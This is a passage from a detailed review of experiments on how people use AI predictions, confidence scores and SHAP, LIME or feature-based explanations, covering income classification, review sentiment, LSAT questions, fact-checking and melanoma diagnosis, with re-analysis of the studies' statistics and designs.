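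Zhang and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between human and model errors. When the model was confident, participants mostly agreed with it already, so their greater willingness to switch to its prediction changed few answers. When the model was unsure, participants' own answers were no more reliable. They were less accurate than the model in all five confidence bands, though the gap was smaller at low confidence.

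The model's lead in accuracy left participants little room to benefit from discounting its predictions. In a two-class task, exactly one side is right whenever the person and the model disagree, so the gap in accuracy equals the share of profiles on which only the model is right minus the share on which only the person is right. The gap here was 10 points. If participants disagreed with the model on 30 of every 100 profiles, the model must have been right on 20 of those and the participants on 10. The model was more accurate than participants even in the 50 to 60 per cent confidence band, so it was right in more than half of the disagreements there too. Participants who couldn't tell which of their own answers were good would have done best by switching to the model's answer every time they disagreed.

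The slight drop in reliance below 60 per cent was therefore, if anything, a mistake, though it cost participants very little. If the model is right in 52 of every 100 near-even disagreements, and a right answer earns 5 cents while a wrong one loses 2, keeping one's own answer costs an average of about a quarter of a cent each time. The experiment can't show whether people would discount near-even predictions when doing so earned them more money, because it didn't for the average participant.

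A better test needs people who know something useful that the model does not. The researchers withheld marital status from the model to give people that advantage, but they suspect the advantage was too small. They also compare their results with an earlier experiment on detecting deception, in which the model was right 87 per cent of the time and people 51 per cent. With a gap that large, anything that makes people follow the model more will raise their accuracy, even if they follow its right and wrong predictions equally.

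### The chart that nine people tested

Zhang and colleagues recruited nine new participants for their second experiment. They saw the model's prediction and a bar chart of how much each attribute had contributed to it, but no confidence score. Orange bars pointed towards an income above $50,000 and blue bars towards one below. The researchers compared these participants with two groups from the first experiment, one that had seen only the prediction and one that had also seen a confidence score.

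Participants who saw the chart switched to the model's answer about equally often at every level of confidence, much like those who saw only the prediction. Those who saw the score switched significantly more often than either of these groups. Final accuracy was lower with the chart, but the differences between the three groups were not significant.

This is weak evidence that charts have no effect. Nine people each judging eight profiles per band gives 72 judgments per band. If they disagreed with the model on 30 per cent of them, each band's switch percentage would be based on about 22 decisions and uncertain by about 20 points either way, even if all nine people behaved alike. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to the two experiments.

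The experiment detected an effect from the confidence score but not from the chart of reasons, using groups of the same size. The chart was therefore probably a less effective signal than the score, though it could still have had a modest effect that the experiment missed.

### How a SHAP chart can hide a toss-up

The charts used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. Like LIME, it gives each feature a positive or negative contribution to a single prediction. SHAP starts from a base value, which is the model's expected output when nothing is known about the case. The contributions then account for the whole difference between the base and the output:

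f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the model's output for the case x, φ₀ is the base value, and φ₁ to φ_M are the contributions of the M features.

SHAP finds a feature's contribution by, in effect, revealing the features one at a time and recording how much the expected output changes when that feature appears. The change can depend on which features are already known, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. Suppose a model uses only marriage and occupation. Its base, the expected output before either is known, is −1.1, and its output for a married manager is 0.6. If marriage comes first, it adds 1.2 and occupation then adds 0.5. If occupation comes first, it adds 0.3 and marriage then adds 1.4. The average contributions are 1.3 for marriage and 0.4 for occupation, and adding them to the base gives the model's output, −1.1 + 1.3 + 0.4 = 0.6.

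Game theorists call these averages Shapley values and use them to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other additive method has all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the model's output, a missing feature contributes nothing, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature matters more. Because of the first property, readers can in principle recover the model's confidence from a SHAP chart, but not from a LIME chart.

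The number of possible orders grows too quickly to try them all, so SHAP often estimates the contributions. One version, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear model much as LIME does, but forces the total to equal the classifier's output, so the total can be right even when individual bars are imprecise.

For many classifiers the output is in log-odds, where zero means 50 per cent. Here is an example with four features:

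| Step | Contribution | Running total | Probability of a high income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | −1.1 | −1.1 | 25.0% |
| Married | +1.3 | 0.2 | 55.0% |
| Manager | +0.4 | 0.6 | 64.6% |
| Little schooling | −0.2 | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| Working hours | −0.3 | 0.1 | 52.5% |

The model predicts "above $50,000" by a narrow margin, but on a bar chart the bar for marriage would be more than three times as long as any other. A reader would see one strong, sensible reason for the prediction and two short bars against it. If schooling and working hours had contributed +0.9 and +0.8 instead, the total would have been 2.3, or 91 per cent, but the longest bar would have been the same.

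This fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that people without training in machine learning may check whether the top features make sense instead of adding up the bars. In both charts they print for low-confidence predictions, marital status is the main reason for predicting a high income. That is a sensible reason, and it would often appear at any level of confidence. Some participants may have ignored the chart or found it overwhelming.

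Readers who do add up the bars can still get the wrong answer by leaving out the base. The four contributions in the table sum to +1.2, which alone would give 77 per cent. The base lowers this to 52.5 per cent because most people in the data do not have high incomes. This mistake is easy to make. *Census income classification with XGBoost*, an official SHAP example that uses the same census data, colours a plot by the sum of each person's contributions. It labels the scale as the log-odds of earning more than $50,000, but the code leaves out the base, so zero on that scale is the model's average output, not a 50 per cent chance.

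Some SHAP charts use probabilities instead of log-odds, and on those a total of 0.5 is a toss-up. Printing the total as a percentage would save readers from having to work this out, but it would also add the confidence score to the chart.

### Four amounts of help

Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, tested scores and charts together. They raised the income threshold to $100,000 to allow for inflation since 1994, and chose profiles on which the model was right 75 per cent of the time. They classed predictions below 65 per cent confidence as low-confidence and those above 80 per cent as high-confidence, and left out the rest. The journal version (2025) reports 120 participants in its abstract but 112 in its methods and conclusions.

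The first group saw only the model's prediction. The second group also saw the confidence score. The third saw both of these and the model's recall for each class, which is the share of the class's actual members that the model identifies correctly. The fourth saw all of this and two SHAP charts, one for the individual prediction and one for the model as a whole.

After each of 16 profiles, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they had relied on the model and that they trusted its prediction. "Reliance" here is therefore self-reported, not a count of how often participants switched. The gaps in the table come from the 2023 preprint and are the differences between ratings for high-confidence and low-confidence predictions.

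| What participants saw | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with help | Reliance gap | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 70.5% | 77.9% | 0.15% | −1.64% |
| Prediction and score | 74.1% | 78.5% | 9.87% | 6.34% |
| The same plus recall | 77.6% | 79.9% | 1.41% | 2.10% |
| The same plus explanations | 76.7% | 78.3% | −1.65% | 8.37% |

Only participants who saw just the prediction and the score reported relying significantly more on confident predictions. The preprint puts the gap at 9.8 per cent, while *Why not both?* puts it at 19.44 per cent. The statistical tests are identical in the two versions, so the first figure seems to be a percentage of the seven-point scale and the second a percentage increase in the rating. A gap of 9.87 per cent of the scale is 0.69 points, which is a 19.4 per cent rise from a rating of about 3.55. The other ratings differ between the versions in a way that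 fits the same explanation.

With help, all four groups reached 78 to 80 per cent accuracy. The journal version concludes that uncertainty estimates were enough to improve accuracy. But the group that saw only predictions gained 7.4 points, more than any other, and finished less than a point behind the group that also saw scores. The predictions-only group had started with the lowest accuracy, so it had the most room to improve.

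### Why the missing gap does not incriminate explanations

The results don't show whether explanations stop people from discounting uncertain predictions, because everyone who saw explanations also saw recall. The group that saw both reported relying no more on confident predictions than on unsure ones, but that gap had already disappeared in the group that saw recall without explanations. To isolate the effect of explanations, the researchers would have needed a fifth group that saw the prediction, the score and the explanations without recall.

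Several accounts fit the results equally well. Recall may have drawn attention away from the score, and explanations may have had no further effect. Explanations might also have removed the gap on their own, or restored it without recall. Any extra information might have had the same effect. Each group also had only about 28 people, so the lack of a significant gap in one group does not mean the gap was zero.

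The trust ratings give further reason to doubt that the explanations were at fault. *Why not both?* reports that participants who saw explanations trusted confident predictions 12.3 per cent more than unsure ones, compared with 9.58 per cent for those who saw only the prediction and score. The first group evidently noticed the difference in confidence, though they did not report relying on the model differently.

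Some direct evidence suggests that people used recall to decide which kind of prediction to follow. When participants were unsure and the model was confident, those who saw recall switched to the model's prediction in 89 per cent of disagreements if it predicted a low income, but in only 41 per cent if it predicted a high one. Among people who saw only the score, the figures were 60 and 57 per cent. These percentages rest on few disagreements, and the researchers did not test them statistically.

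That may not have been a sensible use of it. *Why not both?* describes the model's 91 per cent recall for low incomes as its success rate when predicting a low income. But recall is the share of people with low incomes whom the model identifies correctly. Somebody deciding whether to follow a prediction needs to know the model's precision, which is how often predictions of that kind are right.

Suppose that 250 of 1,000 people have high incomes, that the model is right about 820 of the 1,000, and that its recall for low incomes is 91 per cent. It then correctly identifies about 683 of the 750 low earners and 137 of the 250 high earners, so its recall for high incomes is only 55 per cent. But it predicts a high income for about 204 people (the 137 plus 67 low earners), and about 67 per cent of those predictions are right. A participant who treated 55 per cent as the chance that a high-income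 prediction was right would trust it too little. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, participants should not adjust them for recall, because each probability already gives the chance that the particular prediction is right.

### What the explanations did improve

At the end of the experiment, participants answered nine multiple-choice questions about the model. On four of the five topics, those who had seen explanations did better than the group that saw only predictions: which features matter most and least overall, which mattered most for one person, which change to a profile would reverse the prediction, and what the model would predict for a new profile. Confidence scores and recall did not significantly improve answers on any topic.

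The difference was greatest on the question about one person. Of the participants who had seen explanations, 64.3 per cent answered it correctly, and nobody in the other three groups did. There were eight options, so about ten of the 84 people in those three groups should have been right by guessing. They must have shared a plausible but wrong idea of what the model was using, which the explanations corrected for most of the people who saw them.

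Part of the advantage may come from how the researchers selected participants. People in the explanations group had to answer at least two of three questions about reading the charts to take part, while the other groups took no such test. The test probably removed some less attentive people from the explanations group only, but it is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 64.3 per cent against zero.

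The remaining topic was error detection, for which participants saw a profile with the model's prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. The explanations made no detectable difference. Evidently, people can know which features drive a prediction without knowing whether it is right, and they need the latter to discount predictions well.

### The person's own confidence

*Why not both?* reports that participants rated their reliance 13.35 per cent lower when they were confident in their own answer than when they were unsure, and 4.55 per cent higher when the model was confident than when it was not. On these figures, people's own confidence affected their ratings about three times as much as the model's did.

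In the preprint's units, the model's confidence had an average effect of 2.4 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent for people's own confidence. But the model's figure averages over all four groups, including one that never saw the model's confidence and two in which it made almost no difference. Among participants who saw only the prediction and the score, the model's confidence made a difference of 9.87 per cent. When people had no other information about the prediction, they may have given the score about as much weight as their own confidence.

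The researchers also varied people's confidence only indirectly, by choosing some profiles they expected people to find easy and others they expected to be hard, which they checked with 15 other participants. So the effect of "own confidence" could partly be an effect of the profiles themselves.

Relying less on the model when confident is reasonable if confident people are right more often. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, show where help was useful:

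| Own confidence and model's confidence | Prediction | Plus score | Plus recall | Plus explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure person, confident model | +22.3 | +10.7 | +7.1 | +8.0 |
| Unsure person, unsure model | +5.4 | +8.9 | +8.9 | +6.3 |
| Confident person, unsure model | −2.7 | +0.9 | −1.8 | −2.7 |
| Confident person, confident model | +4.5 | −2.7 | −5.4 | −5.4 |

A confident model helped unsure people most, and this improvement was significant in every group except the one that saw recall without explanations. When the model was also unsure, the estimates for unsure people were still all positive, but only the one for the recall group was significant. A prediction with confidence below 65 per cent can still help somebody who would otherwise be guessing, and ignoring every near-even prediction would have lost that help.

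When both sides were confident, accuracy fell significantly in the explanations group. Papantonis and Belle suggest that explanations may have encouraged overreliance, or that participants had too much information to keep track of. The estimated fall was equally large in the group that saw recall without explanations, so this result can't be attributed specifically to explanations either.

When participants were confident in their own answers, they rated their trust in the model 7.24 per cent higher but reported relying on it less. Their trust was probably higher because they were confident mostly on easy profiles, where the model tended to agree with them. In 29 per cent of the cases where participants and the model agreed, participants rated their reliance below 3 out of 7, so they did not always need its help to reach the same answer.

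To choose well between their own answer and the model's, people need to know roughly how likely they are to be right in each case. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) cites earlier evidence that ordinary people's confidence can be poorly calibrated on this task. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) therefore estimates that likelihood from people's past answers instead of their stated confidence. It uses each participant's answers to 20 profiles to build a computer model of how that person decides, then estimates how likely the person is to be right on 20 more. *Are You Really Sure?* studies people's own confidence directly, using ten predictions averaging 60 per cent confidence and ten averaging 90 per cent.

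The model's confidence may also influence a person's. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), 270 people judged 120 income profiles in three rounds of 40, and saw the model's predictions and confidence only in the middle round. They always gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the model's. The model was right on 80 per cent of the profiles in that round, and its average confidence was also about 80 per cent. Participants alone were right on 64 per cent.

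In the middle round, participants' average confidence moved closer to the model's, and in the last round, without the model, it was still closer than at the start. Their accuracy did not change. In the middle round, 201 of the 270 participants were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the model, so moving further towards the model's confidence would have made them more overconfident. Confidence moved less towards the model's among participants who learned after each profile whether they had been right.

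Overconfident people could discount near-even predictions too much, because they would compare a score of 55 per cent with an inflated estimate of their own accuracy. The results are consistent with this. Among participants who received the model's predictions as advice, those with worse-calibrated confidence rejected more of its correct predictions and also followed fewer of its wrong ones. These are only correlations, and the experiment did not separate near-even predictions from confident ones.

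Every participant saw the model's confidence in the middle round, so the study had no comparison group to show how much practice alone would have raised participants' own confidence. The researchers point out that some people who began more confident than the model became less so, which is some evidence against a general rise. But people who give unusually high ratings in one round tend to give more ordinary ones in the next. The model was also fairly confident on average. A run of near-even predictions might instead lower people's confidence and make them more willing to follow the predictions that deserve the least weight.

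## Reviews and exam questions: showing the case for the other answer

A confidence score can show people that a prediction is doubtful, but it doesn't help them work out which answer is right. Another approach is to show them the case for the model's second choice, perhaps only when the model is unsure. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,626 people. Participants who saw the case for the second choice seemed to agree less often with the model's unsure predictions, but their final answers were not detectably more accurate.

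### A model about as good as the people it advises

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help produce complementary performance, where a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. They listed eight earlier experiments with explanations, including Zhang and colleagues' income experiment. In all eight, the model did better alone than people did with its help. To avoid rewarding people merely for agreeing with a better model, they chose questions on which people and the model were about equally accurate.

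In two of the tasks, participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were mostly positive or negative. The model was right on 84 per cent of each set, and people in pilot studies were right on 87 per cent for beer and 85 per cent for books. The researchers used only reviews with a clear right answer, so the model's low confidence probably came more from its own limits than from ambiguity in the reviews, and a careful reader had a real chance of doing better. The third task had 20 four-option questions from a practice book for the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The model got 65 per cent right and people got 67 per cent.

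One group in each task worked alone. The others all saw the model's answer and confidence score, with different explanations:

| Group | When the model was confident | When the model was unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | No reasons | No reasons |
| Top answer | Reasons for the model's answer | Reasons for the model's answer |
| Top two | Reasons for its first and second choices | Reasons for its first and second choices |
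| Adaptive | Reasons for the model's answer | Reasons for its first and second choices |

For reviews, the reasons were words highlighted by LIME. Another adaptive group saw phrases that a researcher had picked, in case LIME's highlights were too poor to help. For the exam questions, a researcher shortened the practice book's explanations of the right options and wrote similar arguments for the wrong ones.

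In one example, the model wrongly classified a book review as positive with 62.7 per cent confidence. The adaptive display highlighted the most positive sentence in one colour and the most negative in another. Someone who saw only the positive highlight could easily have stopped reading before the review turned negative.

Each group had about 100 people. They saw the model's answer before giving their own and found out after each question whether they were right. On the reviews, they earned 5 cents for each correct answer and a bonus for exceeding 90 per cent accuracy, which they could not reach by copying the model.

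### Better than either alone, with or without reasons

On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time, the model 84 per cent, and people who saw the model's answer and confidence 89 per cent. People who also saw reasons for the top answer were right 88 per cent of the time. In all three tasks, every group that had the model's help was more accurate than either people or the model alone, but no type of explanation did significantly better than the confidence score alone. Phrases picked by a researcher did no better than LIME's highlights.

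The gain on beer reviews could have been larger. If people's errors were independent of the model's, someone who always knew whether to follow their own judgement or the model's would score about 97 per cent. No group saw the model's answer without its confidence score, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the score. The researchers analysed 409 participants' descriptions of how they had used the model, and only 22 per cent mentioned its confidence.

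Reasons for the top answer made people more accurate when the model was right, but on beer reviews and exam questions they also made people less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects largely cancelled out. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result with explanations written by language models. People relied more on the predictions, but their average accuracy did not improve.

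Book reviews were the exception. When the model was wrong, people who saw reasons for its answer were about 5 per cent more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the model's mistakes and learned to rely on it less. In the sample of descriptions, 30 per cent of participants in the book task said they mostly ignored the model, compared with 23 per cent for beer and 11 per cent for the exam. But elsewhere Bansal and colleagues say the model's help had little benefit on books because people and the model made the same mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with people easily seeing the model's mistakes.

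### "Unsure" meant below 89 per cent

The adaptive design treated a prediction as unsure if the model's confidence was below the median, which was 89.2 per cent for beer reviews and 88.9 per cent for book reviews. In each task, the model was right on 24 of the 25 reviews above the median and 18 of the 25 below it.

So most of the "unsure" predictions were far from a coin flip. If their confidence scores were spread evenly between 50 and 89 per cent, the average would be about 70 per cent and only about six of the 25 would be below 60. The experiment is weak evidence about predictions close to a coin flip, because it mostly tested whether people should doubt predictions that were right two and a half times as often as they were wrong.

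A few participants described a similar threshold of their own, below which they tended to distrust the model. It averaged 83 per cent for beer and 89 per cent for books, close to people's own accuracy on the two tasks. The threshold for switching should be roughly equal to that accuracy if the errors are independent.

### Why more doubt did not mean more right answers

Bansal and colleagues report "suggestive" evidence that the adaptive design changed people's agreement. People in the adaptive group agreed less with predictions below the threshold than did people who saw reasons for the top answer only. Lower agreement helps only if the predictions people reject are wrong.

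Suppose that seeing the case for the other answer makes somebody 10 percentage points less likely to agree with each of the 25 unsure predictions, whether it is right or wrong. On average, they will correct 0.7 more of the seven wrong predictions but reject 1.8 more of the 18 right ones, so their accuracy over all 50 reviews will fall by about 2 points. Their accuracy will rise only if their agreement with wrong predictions falls at least 2.6 times as much as their agreement with right ones.

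For predictions that are right 52 per cent of the time, that ratio is only 1.1. Doubting them indiscriminately would barely lower accuracy, and even a slight ability to recognise mistakes would be enough to raise it. The adaptive design might therefore have done better with a threshold of 60 per cent, though it would have affected fewer reviews.

Rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one when there are two options, but it leaves three to choose from on the four-option exam. There, the case for the model's second choice helps only if that choice is right. A researcher had written a convincing argument for every option, so the quality of an argument did little to show which option was right.

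The exam's confidence scores could also mislead, because the researchers rescaled the scores of the top two options to add up to 100 per cent. If the model gave its first choice a 45 per cent chance and its second 30 per cent, participants would see 60 and 40 per cent, without the 25 per cent chance that both were wrong.

On each set of reviews, one of the 25 confident predictions was wrong. People saw reasons only for the wrong answer, so they had to find the mistake without any warning.

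### Two or three answers from a language model

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test of what happens when a model is unsure. They used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, on questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. From most of the question sets, they took the 10% of questions on which the model was least confident. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each.

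The model answered only 37.7 per cent of the 122 test questions correctly. People's majority answers were right on 28.4 per cent of the questions without help and 38.3 per cent with it. The score with help was less than one question above the model's.

Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right. On those it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. When these gains are weighted by the number of questions, about two-thirds of the improvement came from people adopting the model's correct answers. Participants tended to fixate on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. No group saw a single answer, or two answers without explanations, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of showing the case for the second answer.

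The suggestions also seem to have made people's answers less independent of the model's. Xu and colleagues calculated how accurate someone would be if they always knew whether to follow the model or the human majority. The best result, 53.3 per cent, came from combining the model with people who had seen no suggestions.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, researchers showed people three suggested answers with reasons, on all questions instead of only the doubtful ones. They put the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence so that people would not simply choose the first. On questions that the model got wrong, the accuracy of people's majority answers still fell from 36.7 per cent without help to 20.6 per cent with it. In two of the datasets, when the model's top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, participants who chose one of the suggestions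 picked the right one only 11 and 16 per cent of the time. Picking at random would have been right at least twice as often. The wrong answers were evidently persuasive whatever their position on the screen. The comparison was observational, so differences between the groups may account for some of the effect.

An adaptive design also needs a confidence score that is lower when the model is wrong. On the deception questions that Xu and colleagues used, the scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so adding a second argument when confidence was low would have been little better than adding it at random.

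### Whose argument it is

People may give more weight to the case for the other answer if it comes from a second model that actually disagrees. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, asked 178 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They chose 20 reviews on which two models disagreed. The main model was right on 12 of these, so its predictions were fairly close to a coin flip.

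People who also saw the second model's prediction and highlighted words followed the main model's mistakes significantly less often than people who saw only the main model's supporting words, and less often than people who saw highlights for both sides from the main model alone. So two-sided evidence was a weaker warning when people knew that a single model had produced it and still chosen one answer.

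Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, which Reingold and colleagues take as a sign that people did not merely become too sceptical. But if people had agreed 10 percentage points less often with right and wrong predictions alike, their accuracy would have fallen by only 2 points, which is probably too little to detect with about 45 people per group. The result therefore doesn't show that people could tell which predictions were wrong.

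A single language model can also write both arguments, but one of them may be spurious. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people checked claims, some with explanations from a version of ChatGPT much weaker than current models. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune. To argue against it, ChatGPT cited proposals for future missions and concluded that more than one spacecraft had already been there.

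When people saw an explanation for only one answer, and that answer was wrong, they were right 35 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for people without help. Showing arguments for both sides significantly reduced this overreliance. But people who saw both arguments were no more accurate overall than those who read relevant passages from Wikipedia.

### When to show it, and which alternative

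A counter-argument may help more if its timing depends on the person's trust instead of the model's confidence. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, studied laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. After each question, participants rated their trust in a simulated assistant out of 10. If the rating was above 8, the next prediction came with reasons why it might be wrong. In these cases, overreliance fell by 10 to 23 per cent and final accuracy rose by 8 to 20 per cent in disagreements with the assistant.

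Showing the reasons every time helped less. With an overconfident assistant, it led to worse decisions at moments of high trust than showing no reasons did. In a separate test on the science questions, a forced ten-second pause also reduced overreliance, so the counter-arguments may have worked partly by slowing people down.

People are also less likely to adopt a model's answer when they are confident in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements between 27 people and a model on reasoning puzzles. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42 per cent lower odds of adopting the model's answer, after controlling for whether the person and the model were right. Someone already confident in a different answer needs a warning about a near-even prediction less than someone inclined to accept the prediction.

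The most useful alternative to discuss may be the answer the person is likely to give, rather than the model's second choice. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One kind of explanation compared the AI's choice with the mistake that laypeople were most likely to make. People who saw these explanations later scored 47 per cent without help, compared with 32 per cent for people who never had the AI's help, and they learned significantly more than people who saw ordinary one-sided explanations. But when the simulated AI was wrong, the alternative was wrong too, so the comparison could not lead anyone directly to the right answer.

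### Evidence without a recommendation

Some researchers leave out the model's answer and show only evidence for and against each option. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), this led to better decisions and less overreliance than showing a recommendation did. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement. Its participants had to ask for the evidence and made little use of it.

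Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Their accuracy was similar with and without AI recommendations. However, people needed less evidence to answer "yes" when they had a recommendation, and the drop was largest when it came with an explanation and signs of uncertainty. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as those who had no AI. Since people without AI were very reluctant to answer "yes", needing less evidence was not necessarily worse, depending on whether a missed theme or a false alarm does more harm.

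Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people checking facts relied too much on an AI that showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. Their trust was more appropriate when they saw only search results and evidence. Leaving out the verdict loses the least information when it is close to a coin flip, and the evidence may still help people who can judge it.

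## Melanoma diagnosis: doctors given explained but uncertain predictions

Doctors can check a doubtful prediction against expert knowledge that crowd workers lack. But in a study of melanoma diagnosis, clinicians trusted explained predictions about equally whether the classifier was certain or not. The researchers compared only the clinicians' ratings, not their diagnoses, between certain and uncertain predictions, so the result doesn't show that they ignored the warning. In a smaller trial with pharmacists, showing uncertainty changed decisions, but mostly by making them more cautious in general.

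### Explanations built from dermatologists' own features

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish melanomas from nevi (moles) in magnified photographs. Fourteen dermatologists first labelled 3,611 images with known diagnoses, choosing the features that justified each diagnosis from a fixed list and marking where they appeared. Signs of melanoma included grey patterns and black dots at the edge of the lesion, while a single pattern in a single colour suggested a nevus.

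The classifier learned to detect these features instead of predicting the diagnosis directly. It diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two melanoma features, much as dermatologists do with an existing checklist. The features in its explanations were therefore ones it had used to reach the diagnosis, whereas LIME explains a prediction by fitting a separate model afterwards. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on nevi, was 81 per cent.

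Each explanation named a feature and outlined the part of the image that had most influenced its detection. If the feature's calibrated score was above 0.7, the screen described "strong evidence" of it. For lower scores, the paper gives the wording as "some evidence" in one place and "weak evidence" in another. The researchers counted the classifier as certain about an image if at least one feature scored above 0.7. If none did, clinicians saw only the highest-scoring feature, with the weaker wording. They never saw a percentage or a statement of how likely the diagnosis was to be right.

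This rule is a rough guide to how certain a diagnosis is. Suppose a feature counts as present above 0.5 and the features are independent. An image with two melanoma features scored at 0.75 and 0.52 would count as certain, with a 39 per cent chance that both are present, while an image with two features at 0.69 would count as uncertain, with a 48 per cent chance. The paper's main text doesn't give the classifier's accuracy separately for certain and uncertain images. The uncertain diagnoses may have been far from a coin flip, and it is unclear how much less trust they deserved.

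### Three looks at the same lesions

The 116 clinicians who completed the study were nearly all dermatologists, about 70 per cent of them board-certified. Each judged 15 images, one of them a repeat, in three phases at least two weeks apart. In phase 1 they had no support and explained their own diagnoses using the list of features. In phase 2 they saw the classifier's diagnosis, and in phase 3 they also saw its explanation. The researchers told them the classifier's overall error rates, but not that the images were the same each time.

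Clinicians' balanced accuracy rose from 66.2 per cent when working alone to 72.3 per cent with the classifier's diagnosis, then to 73.2 per cent with explanations as well. The second rise was not statistically significant. With explanations, clinicians agreed with the classifier slightly more often (79.5 per cent, up from 77.1). When the classifier was wrong, their agreement rose from 63 to 67.9 per cent, though this increase could have been due to chance.

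*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up study with 76 dermatologists and an improved classifier. Balanced accuracy was a significant 2.8 points higher with explanations, but 20 of the dermatologists did worse with them. All the dermatologists saw the explanations on their second look at the images, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the images again.

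In the 2024 study, clinicians rated their trust in each diagnosis and their confidence in their own from 1 to 10. The researchers report that explanations raised trust by 17.5 per cent and confidence by 12.3 per cent. The mean ratings changed much less:

| Mean rating | Phase 2, classifier certain | Phase 2, classifier uncertain | Phase 3, classifier certain | Phase 3, classifier uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
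| Trust in the diagnosis | 6.74 | 6.67 | 6.95 | 6.96 |
| Confidence in own diagnosis | 7.54 | 7.47 | 7.82 | 7.69 |

Trust rose by about 0.23 points overall, or 3.5 per cent. The figure of 17.5 per cent seems to be an average of the percentage changes for individual images, a method that exaggerates increases. If one rating doubles from 5 to 10 and another halves from 10 to 5, the average change is +25 per cent, although the mean rating is unchanged.

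The trust figures are also not fully consistent. Across phases 2 and 3, mean trust was 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the classifier and 4.8 when they disagreed. Given the number of images in each group, these figures imply a mean of about 7.2 in phase 3, not the published 6.95. At least one of the published means is probably wrong, so the 0.01 difference in trust between certain and uncertain predictions may not be exact.

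### Did the clinicians ignore the warning?

The phase 2 ratings are a useful baseline because clinicians could not yet see how certain the classifier was. Their trust was 0.07 points higher for diagnoses the classifier was certain about, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap disappeared in phase 3, when it should have widened if the warning had lowered trust in uncertain diagnoses. Explanations seem to have raised trust in uncertain diagnoses at least as much as in certain ones. Judging by the published margins of error, though, the warning could have lowered trust by about a quarter of a point without being detected.

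The researchers did not randomise certainty. They compared 1,218 judgments of images for which the classifier's prediction was certain with 496 judgments of other images for which it was uncertain. The two sets of images may have differed in other ways, such as how easy they were for clinicians. Comparing each group with its own phase 2 ratings removes some of this problem. But phase 3 introduced the features, the outlines and the certainty wording together, and uncertain images came with only one feature. Perhaps clinicians accepted a short explanation more easily, which could have offset the effect of the weaker wording. A cleaner test would show every clinician the same image and explanation, and randomise whether the prediction was described as "strong" or "weak".

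Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses offers weak evidence that they noticed the wording. In phase 3 they were 0.13 points less confident when the classifier was uncertain, a statistically significant difference, while the 0.07-point difference in phase 2 was not significant. But the gap grew by only 0.06 points, and the researchers don't report testing whether that growth was more than chance.

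How clinicians responded to uncertain diagnoses matters more, but the published results don't show separately how often they disagreed with certain and uncertain ones. Clinicians could also choose between "nevus (leave in)" and "nevus (excise)", but the researchers counted both as "nevus" when measuring accuracy. A doctor who saw weak evidence for a nevus might sensibly have decided to remove it just in case, since missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless mole. That response to the warning would not affect the accuracy figures. The researchers have published the clinicians' responses, so others may be able to check.

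### What agreement does to trust ratings

Clinicians' trust was 2.75 points higher when they agreed with the classifier, a far larger difference than any other factor in the study made. The rating therefore seems to have largely reflected whether the classifier's diagnosis matched the clinician's own, which makes it a poor measure of discounting. If the warning had led clinicians to reject an extra 5 per cent of uncertain diagnoses, and trust had changed only because of those disagreements, mean trust would have fallen by 0.14 points, which the study could easily have missed.

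Agreement would explain why clinicians trusted certain and uncertain diagnoses equally if they agreed with both equally often, but the published results don't show whether they did. It is also unclear whether clinicians reject a diagnosis because they distrust it, or distrust it because they have already reached a different one.

When clinicians agreed with a melanoma diagnosis, they gave somewhat higher trust ratings if the classifier's features overlapped with those they had chosen in phase 1. The correlation was only 0.23, and for nevi it was slightly negative. Clinicians may have judged an explanation more by whether it matched their own reasons than by how strongly it was worded. Two clinicians' reasons also overlapped little, with an average of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost the same as between a clinician and the classifier.

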